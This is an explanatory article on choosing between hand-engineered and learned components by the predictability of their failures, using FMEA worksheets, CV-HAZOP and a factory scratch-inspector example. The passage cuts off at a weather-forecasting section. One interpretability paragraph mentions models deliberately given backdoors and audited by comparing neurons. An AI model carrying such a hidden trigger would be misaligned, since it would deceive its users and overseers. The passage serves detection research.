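# Predictable failure modes as a reason to choose hand-engineered or learned components

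## The choice between learned and hand-engineered components

Many machines have a component that makes a judgement, such as whether a scan shows a crack, whether an aircraft should climb or whether a car should brake. Engineers can write the steps of the decision themselves, as rules, thresholds, geometry or a physical model, or they can fit a statistical model to examples, today usually a neural network. The learned component often makes fewer mistakes, but engineers can usually predict how the hand-engineered one will fail.

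A factory might use a camera to check metal parts for scratches. A digital photograph is a grid of brightness values, in this case from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and under a lamp at a low angle a scratch shows up as a thin bright line. An engineer who writes the inspection program by hand might start with an edge filter, which computes how sharply the brightness changes around each pixel. If the change is *a* from left to right and *b* from top to bottom, the edge strength is √(*a*² + *b*²). The program then keeps only the pixels with an edge strength above a threshold, say 40. It joins neighbouring pixels into shapes, measures them, and rejects the part if any shape is longer than 30 pixels and at least five times as long as it is wide.

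Anyone who has read those steps can predict some of the program's failures. If the lamp ages and loses a third of its brightness, a scratch with an edge strength of 55 drops to about 37, and the program passes the part. If a drop of oil splits a 40-pixel scratch into two pieces, both are too short to count. Both cases are missed defects, meaning real defects that an inspection passes as good. A stray hair can cause a false call, in which the program reports a sound part as defective, because the hair is long, thin and bright.

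For the learned version, people photograph several thousand parts and label each one scratched or sound. A training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The network turns an image into a score between 0 and 1, and parts that score above a cut-off go into the reject bin. Nobody wrote a rule about brightness or length. If the training photographs included dim ones, the network may still work well as the lamp ages, and it may detect the broken scratch too.

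The network will still make mistakes, and the engineer can say much less about these. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces the errors of learned vision systems to gaps in the training data, a tendency to do worse on uncommon cases, accidental correlations, and wrong labels. In its example of an accidental correlation, a system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Similarly, if most of the scratched parts in the factory's training set came from one supplier, whose metal has a slightly duller finish, the network might partly be responding to the finish. The engineer can list accidental correlation as a possible cause of error, but cannot say what correlates with what, or which parts will trigger the error.

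### Terms

The scratch checker is a component, which is a part of a larger system with a defined input, output and task. A component is hand-engineered if people specified the steps it follows to make a decision, and learned if people fitted its behaviour to data.

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a component can fail to do its task. It is predictable if someone can name it, and the conditions that cause it, before it happens. The conditions matter most because safeguards depend on them. Nobody can build a safeguard knowing only that "the network will sometimes miss scratches." But if a factory manager knows that the program misses a scratch of strength 55 once the lamp has lost more than about 27% of its brightness, they can use a light meter to check the lamp.

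Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence others can check, that a system is acceptably safe or reliable. For the hand-written checker, some of that evidence comes from reading its steps and reasoning about them, and some from testing. For a large network, nearly all of it comes from testing. The National Academies found that mathematical methods for proving properties of networks cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large, deep networks. Tests measure how often the component errs on parts like the tested ones, and they are weaker evidence about parts that differ.

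### Determinism, explanation and predictable failure

Many sets of written rules are both deterministic and explainable, but neither property guarantees that their failures are predictable. People who prefer written rules often defend them as "deterministic" or "explainable", and treating all three properties as the same causes much confusion.

A deterministic component always gives the same output for the same input. A frozen model, which is a learned model that no longer changes after approval, can be fully deterministic, although on some hardware engineers must first remove tiny rounding differences. A tester can then reproduce a fault, and last year's test results still describe the component in use this year. But repeatable results on tested photographs don't guarantee correct results on untested ones. A greyscale image of a million pixels can take 256^1,000,000 different values, and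 a factory will test a few thousand. The factory may also introduce a new alloy or lamp as soon as the day after approval.

Explaining a failure after it happens is different from predicting it. When a network misclassifies a photograph, an analyst may be able to work out which region of the image drove the score. Once people discovered the bear classifier's use of snow, the explanation was complete and simple, but they needed it before anyone relied on the system. Explaining one error also puts no upper limit on the number of unrelated errors that remain.

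Engineers can list a predictable failure mode beforehand, even if the component is not deterministic. They can predict the kind of failure and its conditions, but seldom when it will happen. For example, nobody can predict when a worn relay will stick, but engineers still list "sticks open" as a failure mode, with wear as the cause, and fit a second relay.

A frozen network is deterministic and may be partly explainable, but it still lacks a list of its failure modes. Writing a component by hand does not guarantee such a list either. A program of a hundred thousand lines can be fully deterministic, and an engineer can trace any single output back through it, yet its rules may interact in ways nobody has considered. The Boeing 737 MAX and the Mars helicopter Ingenuity both had accidents involving hand-engineered components.

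### Failure mode and effects analysis

The standard way of making such a list is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). It grew out of American military reliability work, though writers disagree about when and where. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) dates it to 1949 and notes that other authors give different years and inventors. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) credits NASA in 1971, but that cannot be right, because NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) had already guided work on the Apollo programme for five years. FMECA is a version of FMEA that also ranks the failures. Carmakers adopted the method around the same period, and it has since spread to medicine and many other fields.

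The fullest early account is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The analyst first defines what each item in the system does, the surroundings it works in, and what counts as failure, then draws block diagrams that trace how one item's output feeds the next. The analyst then goes through the items one at a time and writes down every way each could fail. So that this doesn't depend on inspiration, the department supplied a checklist to apply to every function. It covers operating too early, failing to operate when needed, working intermittently, failing to stop, losing output, giving a degraded output, and any failure peculiar to the system.

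Each failure mode gets a line on a worksheet. Here is how a line might read for the scratch checker with the ageing lamp.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identification number | SC-014 |
| Item | Scratch checker |
| Function | Reject scratched parts |
| Failure mode and cause | Misses shallow scratches; ageing lamp lowers edge strength below the threshold |
| Operating phase | Normal production |
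| Effects: local, next level up, end | Part marked good; part goes to assembly; customer receives a scratched product |
| Detection method | None at present |
| Compensating provisions | None at present; a light meter could stop the line |
| Severity class | IV (minor), for a decorative part |
| Remarks | Replace the lamp on a schedule |

The severity class runs from I, catastrophic, for failures that may cause death or the loss of the aircraft, ship or missile, to IV, for those that lead only to unscheduled repairs. The department told analysts to assign the class based on the worst potential consequence. If the part were a load-bearing bracket in which a scratch could grow into a fatal crack, the same line would be class I.

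The team then looks for design changes that remove or control the failure, checks what else those changes affect, and records whatever it could not fix. Listing the lamp failure in an FMEA is useful because it leads the team to add a light meter.

Analysts normally assume one failure at a time, so they can miss combinations of failures. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2024) keeps this assumption. The Department of Defense partly allowed for combinations by asking analysts to consider a second failure wherever the operator could not detect the first. The 1980 procedure also excluded software. Goddard's covers code that makes decisions, and engineers have analysed learned components too. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), for example, analyses a network that looks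 for lesions in cancer patients' scans. The completeness of the resulting list depends on the people making it and on the method. When Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students analyse three safety-critical systems, FMEA found fewer distinct software safety requirements than a newer technique built around control loops.

### The risk priority number

A long worksheet needs an order of attack. For hardware with known failure rates, the Department of Defense offered a formula for the criticality of one failure mode:

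*C* = β × α × λ × *t*

Here λ is the part's failure rate, *t* the operating time, α the share of the part's failures that take this form, and β the chance that such a failure leads to the loss in question. Suppose a lamp fails 10 times per million hours, 30% of those failures involve dimming rather than going out, half of the dimming failures lead to a loss, and the period is 2,000 hours. Then *C* = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.00001 × 2,000 = 0.003, or about three losses for every thousand such periods. The terms can be multiplied because each is a rate, a time or a probability.

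Often nobody has those numbers. The usual substitute, above all in the car industry, is to have a team of experts score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity (S), on occurrence (O), meaning how often the cause arises, and on difficulty of detection (D). A 10 is always the bad end, so D = 10 means that existing checks will almost certainly not catch the failure. Some accounts get this backwards: Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, give 10 to the failures most likely to be detected, which would push the easily caught ones up the list. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, or RPN:

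RPN = S × O × D

It runs from 1 to 1,000, and teams work from the top down, or act on everything above a cut-off. (NASA Goddard Space Flight Center uses scales of 1 to 5 instead, with the same multiplication.)

A rare failure that could kill someone, but that the checks usually catch, scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. A moderate nuisance that is moderately common and moderately hard to spot scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A team with a cut-off of 50 would fix the nuisance but not the potentially fatal failure.

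The example reflects a general weakness in the method, which *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls "seriously flawed". The underlying problem is that the scores are ordinal, so they give only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, and multiplication treats it as if it were. The scale also has gaps (no three scores multiply to anything between 900 and 1,000), and a one-point increase in a score can change the RPN by very different amounts. Raising D by one adds 4 to the RPN when S and O are both 2, and 81 when they are both 9. Very different failures can also get the same RPN. Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure scoring 10 × 8 × 3 with one scoring 3 × 8 × 10, both of which come to 240. The few cases of the first that escape inspection can kill, while the second can at worst annoy a customer slightly.

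In June 2019 two car-industry bodies, the American AIAG and the German VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with a table of action priorities (AIAG, 2019). *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management* (Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic, 2021) reproduces the table, which sorts all 1,000 combinations of scores into high, medium or low, with severity counting most, then occurrence, then detection. If the rating is high, the team must either find an improvement or write down why the present controls are good enough. If it is low, the team can decide whether to act.

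The table separates the two failures that tied at 240, rating the deadly one high and the annoying one lower. It also corrects some rankings that the RPN gets the wrong way round. For example, it rates 10/2/5 (RPN 100) medium and 5/5/5 (RPN 125) low. It does not reverse the pair of 40 and 64, because it rates both low. That may be defensible for a failure that is rare and usually caught. But the older manual, despite its bad arithmetic, would have flagged that failure under a separate rule that any severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever the RPN.

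The RPN is still in use, even though a newer handbook replaced it. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which covers radiotherapy checks, multiplies three scores from 1 to 10, with a footnote warning that the scores are ordinal and were assigned by experts. For choosing between components, listing the failure modes matters more than ranking them, because a team cannot score a failure that nobody has written down. The team can still fit the light meter while disagreeing over whether the lamp deserves a 4 or a 6.

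### The question

Suppose the factory tries both checkers on the same 10,000 scratched parts. The rules miss 300 and the network misses 100. The engineers trace nearly all of the 300 to dim lamps, oil and shallow scratches, and they know roughly what it would cost to deal with each. They can't tell what the network's 100 misses have in common, or whether next month's delivery will contain ten times as many parts like them. But the network lets through 200 fewer scratched parts on this test, and a customer who receives a scratched part is helped little by the engineers' having predicted the miss. At what point should a list of failure modes outweigh a lower error rate?

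## Failure analysis of a rule-based and a learned inspector compared

An FMEA worksheet for each version of the scratch checker shows what engineers know about the rules but not about the network. Suppose the checker must also report where each scratch is, so that a polishing arm can grind it out, and must answer within 200 milliseconds, before the part reaches the reject gate. Either version can then fail in four ways: it can miss a scratch, report one that isn't there, give the wrong location, or answer too late.

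### The worksheet for the rules

Glare can make the rule-based program miss a scratch. Suppose the metal around a scratch normally has a brightness of 150 and the scratch 205. The edge strength is the difference, 55, which is above the threshold of 40, so the program finds the scratch. Then a slightly tilted part reflects the lamp into the lens, which adds 120 to every pixel in the patch containing the scratch. The metal would read 270 and the scratch 325, but the camera records nothing above 255, so both saturate at 255. The edge filter finds no edge, and the program passes the part.

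Weaker glare can have the same result. If the reflection adds only 80, the metal reads 230 and the scratch 255, a difference of 25. The engineer can work out from the rule that on metal with a brightness of 215 or more, a vertical scratch can never exceed its surroundings by more than 40. A diagonal scratch is slightly easier to detect, because both terms in the edge formula contribute. The program can therefore flag any patch of metal at 215 or above and have the part photographed again from another angle.

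| Output failure | Physical cause | What happens in the program | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed scratch | Tilted part reflects the lamp into the lens | Pixels saturate; the filter finds no edge | Flag metal at 215 or brighter; take a second photograph |
| False call | Hair on the part | The hair passes the tests for length and shape | Blow air across the part; take a second photograph and see whether the line has moved |
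| Misplaced scratch | Camera bracket works loose | The program finds the scratch but converts pixels to millimetres using the old camera position | Print a mark on the fixture; stop the line if the mark shifts in the image |
| Late answer | Metal chips cover the part | The program has thousands of short edges to join and measure | After 150 milliseconds, send the part to a person |

In each row, the engineer can trace the failure from something in the factory, through a step in the program, to a wrong output. The list is incomplete (it has no row for a hair lying across a patch of glare, for instance), but each row gives the factory something to measure or fix.

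### The worksheet for the network

| Output failure | Causes the team can name | Which parts will trigger it? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed scratch | Too few examples of some kind of scratch; accidental correlation | Mostly unknown | A person rechecks a sample of the passed parts |
| False call | Wrong labels; surfaces absent from the training photographs | Mostly unknown | A person rechecks the rejected parts |
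| Misplaced scratch | Careless position labels; loose camera bracket | Known for the bracket only | The printed mark, for the bracket only |
| Late answer | Another program is using the processor | Any part that arrives while the processor is busy | The same time limit |

The team can fill in the first column as easily as before. The last row is simpler than it was for the rules, because an ordinary image network does the same amount of arithmetic for every photograph, while the rules take longer on a messy one. The team can also predict that the network will miss a scratch under full saturation, because the photograph no longer contains the scratch. The team can't predict what the network will do under weaker glare. It might detect a scratch that is only 25 levels brighter than the metal, or it might do so on some finishes and not others, and no engineer can determine its limit by reading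 its millions of internal numbers.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gives part of a similar worksheet for a network that detects pedestrians. Its six rows connect types of error to weaknesses in the model and then to causes, such as an under-specified task or accidental correlations in the training data. These causes all concern how people trained the network, not conditions on the street such as low sun or a pedestrian carrying an umbrella. Two rows, both for wrong classifications, have no safeguard during driving.

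Not knowing the condition also weakens safeguards that rely on repetition. Burton notes that later processing can filter out scattered errors more easily than consecutive ones. Suppose the network misses 1% of scratches and the factory photographs every part three times. If the misses were independent, the network would miss only one scratch in a million in all three photographs. But if it misses a scratch because the metal is unusually shiny, it will probably miss it in the other two photographs as well, because the metal will be just as shiny in them.

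Some conditions don't even have a name. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, a network learned to outline the liver from CT scans of patients with liver tumours, and did it well on test images. A small, calculated change to a scan then made its outline clearly worse:

*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(∇ₓ*C*)

*x* is the original image, *C* measures the network's error, and ∇ₓ*C* gives the direction in which changing each pixel would increase that error. Every pixel is made lighter or darker by the same small amount ε, whichever increases the error. A person can hardly see the difference. A factory camera is very unlikely to produce such a pattern by accident, and the paper recommends these images mainly as a worst-case test. Still, an FMEA team could not have listed this particular faint pattern in the cause column beforehand.

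### ML FMEA

An FMEA works through a series of steps. Nobody wrote the steps inside a network, but people do follow steps to build one. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) apply the worksheet to these building steps, much as carmakers apply it to an assembly line. The work came from the self-driving company Torc Robotics and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland.

The method has eleven stages: request, collect, load, validate and preprocess the data; train, tune, analyse and deploy the model; validate it on unseen data; and analyse feedback from use. At each stage, the team uses short guide words to think of possible failures. Two preprocessing rows from the ready-made template read roughly as follows.

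| Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Recommended practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Insufficient data processing | Poor handling of missing values introduces biases | Standardise data cleaning |
| Incorrect | Insufficient data preprocessing | Wrong normalisation or scaling distorts relationships in the data | Automate feature engineering (the choice of quantities to compute from the raw data) |

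The scaling row covers a mistake that could easily happen with the scratch checker. Before training, engineers often divide every brightness value by 255 to get a range of 0 to 1. If the factory program leaves out the division, the network receives numbers 255 times too large, and its scores become unreliable. A team going through the template may well think of this. Automated feature engineering seems an odd remedy, though. A simple check that the training and factory images have the same range would be more useful.

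Other rows deal with assurance, including a recommendation against letting a deployed model continue to learn, because nobody has tested the result, and a warning that an unrepresentative test set can give a false sense of reliability. All this helps a team build a better network. But "insufficient data collected" only explains why the network might miss scratches, without identifying which ones. The team can collect more varied photographs but won't know whether they include the ones that matter.

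In 2025 Schmitt and colleagues wrote that the method still needed a proof of concept. In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) describe applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, and call the method "proven". They added a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system, and a stage for constructing the ground truth (the answers that training treats as correct) or the reward signals. They also wrote new criteria for scoring severity, occurrence and detection, because the traditional ones were ambiguous when teams applied them to model development.

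The ground-truth stage is an improvement for systems like the scratch checker, because if a tired worker labels faintly scratched items as sound, the network learns to pass them. These changes make the worksheet more complete and easier to score. Testing whether it predicts failures would require comparing a worksheet written before deployment with the failures that followed.

### CV-HAZOP

A team can also list the conditions that make images hard for any program to interpret. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues did this for computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*, using hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method that originated in the chemical industry. They chose it over FMEA because it works when analysts know little about the system at the start, and because its guide words help people think of things they would otherwise miss.

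They began with a model of how information gets from a scene to a program. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, bounces off objects, and enters a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. Anything that loses information along the way is a hazard. They divided this path into seven locations and described each by its parameters, such as the intensity of a light source or the transparency of the medium. They then combined every parameter with every guide word, such as "no", "more", "less", "part of" or "faster", and asked what each combination could mean.

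Combining 52 parameters with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some suggested several hazards and others none, and after a year's work the list had 947 entries. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) gives a later total of over 1,000.

In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, "light source", "intensity" and "more" combine to give overexposure, which is the first half of the glare row in the rule-based worksheet. Other entries also apply to the scratch camera. Light from behind the camera may hide small surface irregularities that are the same colour as their surroundings, which is a good reason to keep the lamp at a low angle. If the light has moved from its expected position, an algorithm trained on the old scenes will detect less.

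Zendel and colleagues applied the list to stereo vision, in which a program works out distances by matching points between two photographs. Of the 947 entries, 289 were relevant. The experts looked for those hazards in three widely used test datasets, and even the one with the most, a set of street scenes, contained only 76. An algorithm could do very well on all three datasets without being tested on most of the conditions that the experts expected to cause trouble.

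The experts also marked the hazardous areas in the images and ran six stereo algorithms on them. On the two indoor datasets, the error rate in the marked areas was 1.15 to 1.97 times the rate for the whole image. Boxes of the same size in random places had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas did not explain the difference. The street results also showed higher error rates in the marked areas but were erratic, because the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances often failed on the same dark or reflective surfaces.

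This is good evidence that people can predict difficult conditions for a vision program. However, all six algorithms used hand-engineered matching methods. A network might have learned to cope with some of the same hazards, and might have weaknesses unrelated to lost information. For example, a network that learned to associate scratches with dull metal can give a shiny part the wrong score even when the light is even and the photograph is perfect.

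For a network, the checklist is mainly a plan for testing. The factory can photograph scratched parts under each relevant condition and measure how many the network misses. If it misses 30% when the lamp is 10 degrees out of place, the team knows a condition under which the network fails and can fit a bracket that holds the lamp still. This testing takes a lot of work, since a hundred photographs for each of 289 hazards makes 28,900 photographs, and the hazards also form 41,616 possible pairs.

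### Hazard contribution modes

Both of the scratch checker's worksheets cover only harm from wrong outputs. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, also consider harm from accurate outputs. They sort harmful outputs by whether they are accurate or in error, and by whether they are expected, which roughly means consistent with what developers saw when validating the model.

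If a car's lane-keeping network correctly measures the distance to lane markings that road workers have replaced, its output is expected and accurate, but the car may drift into the next lane. If small sensor errors lead the network to place the lane boundary too far away, its output is expected but in error. An unmanned aircraft might bank left to avoid a collision because its training rewarded that move, although the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. That output is unexpected but accurate, at least by the standard used in training. If a network overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, its output is unexpected and in error.

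The scratch checker could also reject sound parts after detecting a scratch correctly. If the scratch is on the clamp that holds the parts, a network that detects it will send them to the reject bin. A team that listed only detection errors might overlook this failure.

The safeguards also differ by category. Smith and colleagues think developers can largely prevent the expected kinds through better data, training objectives and tests. For the unexpected kinds, they rely more on protection during operation, such as a separate run-time monitor that checks outputs and can override them. They intend the modes for use alongside FMEA and don't claim that the four are complete. The modes also don't identify the inputs that lead to harm. "Unexpected with error" covers every harmful mistake that nobody saw in testing, so the team can use it as a reminder to prepare for unlisted failures, but it doesn't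 specify what those failures are.

### Searching for groups of failures

Once a network has made enough mistakes on labelled photographs, a team can look for what the mistakes have in common. They typically convert each photograph into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar numbers. They then use these numbers to group similar images and pick out the groups with unusually high error rates. A person or a language model looks at each of these groups and tries to describe it.

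The factory's network missed 100 of 10,000 scratched parts, or 1%. Suppose a search finds a group of 400 photographs that contains 40 of the misses, and an engineer notices that all 400 show shiny metal from the smaller suppliers. The miss rate is 10% in that group and about 0.6% among the rest. The team can write "misses scratches on shiny metal" in the worksheet, send shiny parts to a person, and collect more photographs of them for training.

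These searches can find patterns that aren't there. If someone splits photographs at random into 1,000 groups of 20, and the network misses 1% of scratches regardless of group, about 17 groups will have a miss rate of 10% or more by chance. The engineer therefore has to photograph new shiny parts and check whether the network does badly on those too.

They can also miss real patterns. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, tested search methods in 1,235 settings where they already knew which group of inputs the model handled badly. The settings covered everyday photographs, medical images and time series. Their own method accurately identified the group in only 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points better than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%.

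A factory would have a harder time, because it wouldn't know whether there was a group left to find. No search can find a group that is absent from the photographs. If next month's parts are the first to have a brushed finish, the factory may learn nothing about them from this month's mistakes. CV-HAZOP helps more in such cases, because its guide words can prompt someone to ask about an unfamiliar surface before the parts arrive.

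### Interpretability as a source of failure lists

An engineer who understood what the network's parts compute might be able to predict its mistakes before seeing any. If they found an internal unit that responds to dull metal and saw that it raises the scratch score, they could predict missed scratches on shiny parts as soon as training ended. The learned worksheet lacks this link between the network's parts and its failures. Interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a network compute, might in principle supply it.

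For years, many researchers doubted that individual neurons in a neural network meant much on their own. In a well-known example, a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata instead interprets the neuron as responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

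When interpretability researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, raise that share to 99–100%. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function.

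Knowing that a neuron detects V shapes helps an engineer writing an FMEA decide what to photograph next. The engineer still can't predict from this alone what the network will do with a V-shaped bracket, because many other neurons also contribute to the final score. Even with a complete set of neuron descriptions, the engineer would have to work out which combinations of neurons cause errors on real parts.

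The number of neurons involved may be a serious obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) for their prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so an engineer tracing one of its decisions would have far more to follow. The 2.9% is also an average, which can include large changes on a few rare inputs, and those are often the ones a failure analysis needs to find.

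In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers also found neurons more interpretable than earlier work had assumed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) summarise this work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* as showing that neurons in language models rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. When Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for safety work, the neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

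Their result closest to failure prediction concerns hidden behaviours. Researchers had used further training to give some models deliberate faults, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it receives a particular trigger. Shone and Dunlap could help an auditor find the hidden behaviour by comparing each neuron before and after that training. A network's internals can therefore sometimes reveal a fault, but this comparison required a version of the model from before the fault. A scratch checker has no sound earlier version, because it picks up its reliance on dull metal during the same training that teaches it to find scratches.

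Critics also doubt that researchers understand much so far. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Hilton's figure and the 90% estimate could both be right, because researchers can identify the main function of most neurons and still understand very little of what the neurons do together.

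Cammarata's and Anthropic's findings don't yet show that engineers can predict a network's ordinary, accidental failures from its neurons. The scratch checker would be a good place to test this. Engineers could study the network, write down which kinds of scratched part they expect it to miss, and only then photograph a few hundred of each. If the network missed 10% of these parts, against 1% overall, they would have found a predictable failure mode before it cost the factory money.

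## How to weigh known failures against a lower error rate

A fair comparison between a hand-engineered and a learned component counts the expected harm that remains after all safeguards have acted, which is the residual risk:

*R* = Σ (*pᵢ* × *uᵢ* × *cᵢ*) + *H*

The sum covers the failure modes on the list. For each one, *pᵢ* is its probability (or, over a year, the expected number of times it happens), *uᵢ* is the share of those failures that the safeguards don't catch, and *cᵢ* is the harm from each failure that gets through. *H* is the expected harm from unlisted failure modes. The component with the lower *R* is better.

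The sum is standard in risk analysis. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of something that can go wrong, its likelihood and its consequences, and extends the definition to deal with incomplete lists. In the formula, *H* stands for whatever is missing from the list. Written rules tend to move harm from *H* into the sum, so engineers can design safeguards against it. A learned component may fail so rarely that it depends less on safeguards.

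### A worked example

In an invented example, a factory makes 200,000 parts a year, of which 10,000 are defective. Every missed defect costs the same, so counting the misses is enough.

The rule-based inspector misses 800 defective parts a year, 700 of them under two known conditions, glare and a dim lamp. A sensor detects those conditions 95% of the time and sends the part to a person, who finds 90% of the defects. The person therefore receives 665 of the 700 and finds about 598, so about 102 get through. The other 100 misses have no known explanation and no safeguard, so about 202 defective parts get through each year in total.

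The learned inspector misses only 300 defective parts. Nobody knows what they have in common, but the network also produces a confidence score, and parts with low confidence go to the same person. The score flags 30% of the misses, or 90 parts, and the person finds 81 of those, leaving 219 undetected.

The less accurate inspector starts with 500 more misses but still wins, by only 17 parts. A small change in any of four assumptions would reverse the result.

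| Assumption | Value in the example | The learned inspector wins if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the network's misses that the score flags | 30% | above about 37% |
| Share of the known conditions that the sensor recognises | 95% | below about 92% |
| Share of defects that the person finds | 90% | below about 87% |
| Rule-based misses that fall under the known conditions | 700 of 800 | below about 680 |

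The third row shows that the rules depend heavily on the person, who has to find defects in 665 parts that the rules passed, compared with 90 that the network passed. The last row shows how accurate the list has to be. If engineers have overestimated, even by 3%, how many misses their two conditions explain, they have chosen the wrong inspector.

### The cost of checking

The sensor detects glare and dim light, not defects, so it also sends the person many sound parts. If the two conditions affect 8% of production, or 16,000 parts a year, the sensor sends 15,200 of them for review. Suppose the network's score flags only 2% of production, or 4,000 parts. At a minute per part, the person spends about 253 hours a year reviewing parts from the rule-based inspector and 67 hours reviewing parts from the network.

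If a minute of the person's time costs $1, the factory pays $11,200 more to catch about 17 more defects, or roughly $640 each. That would be a waste of money for a decorative part with a $20 refund, but cheap for a bracket that holds up an engine.

The factory could also make the network's threshold stricter until it too flags 15,200 parts, so that both inspectors take up the same amount of the person's time. Even if the extra 11,200 parts were chosen at random, the share of the network's misses that get flagged would rise from 30% to about 34%. If the network's score were only somewhat better than chance at picking those parts, that share would pass 37%, and the network would do better than the other inspector.

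A heavy workload may also make the person less careful. If they find only 85% of the defects when reviewing 15,200 parts, the rule-based total rises to 235, which is worse than the network's total of 219 with a lighter workload.

### A month of unfamiliar material

Now suppose the factory uses a new alloy for one month and makes about 833 defective parts in that time. The network was not trained on photographs of this alloy. It misses 20% of the defects, and the score flags only a tenth of these misses because the network gives most of its wrong answers with high confidence. The network's total for the year rises from 219 to 352.

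If scratches show up on the alloy as clearly as before, the rule-based total stays at 202. If they are fainter, the rules might miss 30% of that month's defects, and the sensor would not help because it measures only the light.

| Defects that get through in a year | Rule-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| No new alloy | 202 | 219 |
| New alloy affects only the network | 202 | 352 |
| New alloy affects both | 435 | 352 |
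| New alloy affects both, and a person checks every part that month | 268 | 284 |

The third row shows that a hand-engineered component can also have a large *H*, but its engineers can find this out easily. If the inspector uses the scratch checker's edge threshold of 40, they can scratch a piece of the new alloy, photograph it and measure the edge strength. If it is 30, they will know before production starts that the rules will miss such scratches. For the network, they would need to photograph many scratched pieces and count the misses, or have a person check everything until they had done so. Either way, someone first has to notice that the alloy has changed.

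### Confidence scores and novelty detectors

The learned inspector's result depends on how many of its own mistakes it can flag. The simplest way to flag them is with a confidence threshold. If the network rejects parts that score above 0.5, the factory can treat parts that score between 0.2 and 0.8 as doubtful and send them to a person.

The scores are most useful if they are calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies. Of 1,000 parts with a score of 0.9, about 900 should be scratched. According to the National Academies, calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data must closely resemble what the component will receive in use. A score calibrated on the old alloy may therefore be badly wrong on the new one.

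Even perfect calibration doesn't let a factory find every mistake. In the example, 210 of the network's misses are among the roughly 186,000 parts that it passes with confidence. A perfectly calibrated network would give those parts an average score of about 0.001, correctly, because about one in a thousand is defective. The person would still have to check many sound parts to find the 210.

Engineers can also train several networks and compare their answers. Disagreement suggests the training data contained too few examples of that kind of part. But networks trained on the same photographs can make the same mistake, and then they will agree.

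A novelty detector is meant to recognise inputs unlike anything in the training data. It typically compares the network's internal representation of a new image with its representations of training images. But as the National Academies explain, networks learn to represent only the features they need for the training task. If every training part was the same colour, the network may not have learned to represent colour, and the detector could fail to flag a part with a copper coating.

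A novelty detector is also hard to test. Once engineers have collected examples of an unfamiliar alloy, they will usually want to train the network on them, and then the alloy is no longer unfamiliar. They can keep some examples back for testing, or vary things like colour and size, but only in ways they have thought of.

Another option is to check whether the system is still operating under the conditions it was designed for. The National Academies give the example of a driving system designed for motorways in daylight and good weather, which could use satellite positioning to check the road and a camera to check for fog. If the fog check is learned, it will sometimes be wrong too. A factory can often use a simpler check, such as a barcode that identifies the alloy. A barcode check can fail in only a few ways, such as a wrong label, and it doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

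### Weather forecasts and record-breaking extremes

Weather forecasting offers a real comparison between equation-based and learned components. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs HRES, a model that calculates future weather from equations for atmospheric physics. Learned models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi are neural networks trained on decades of past weather.

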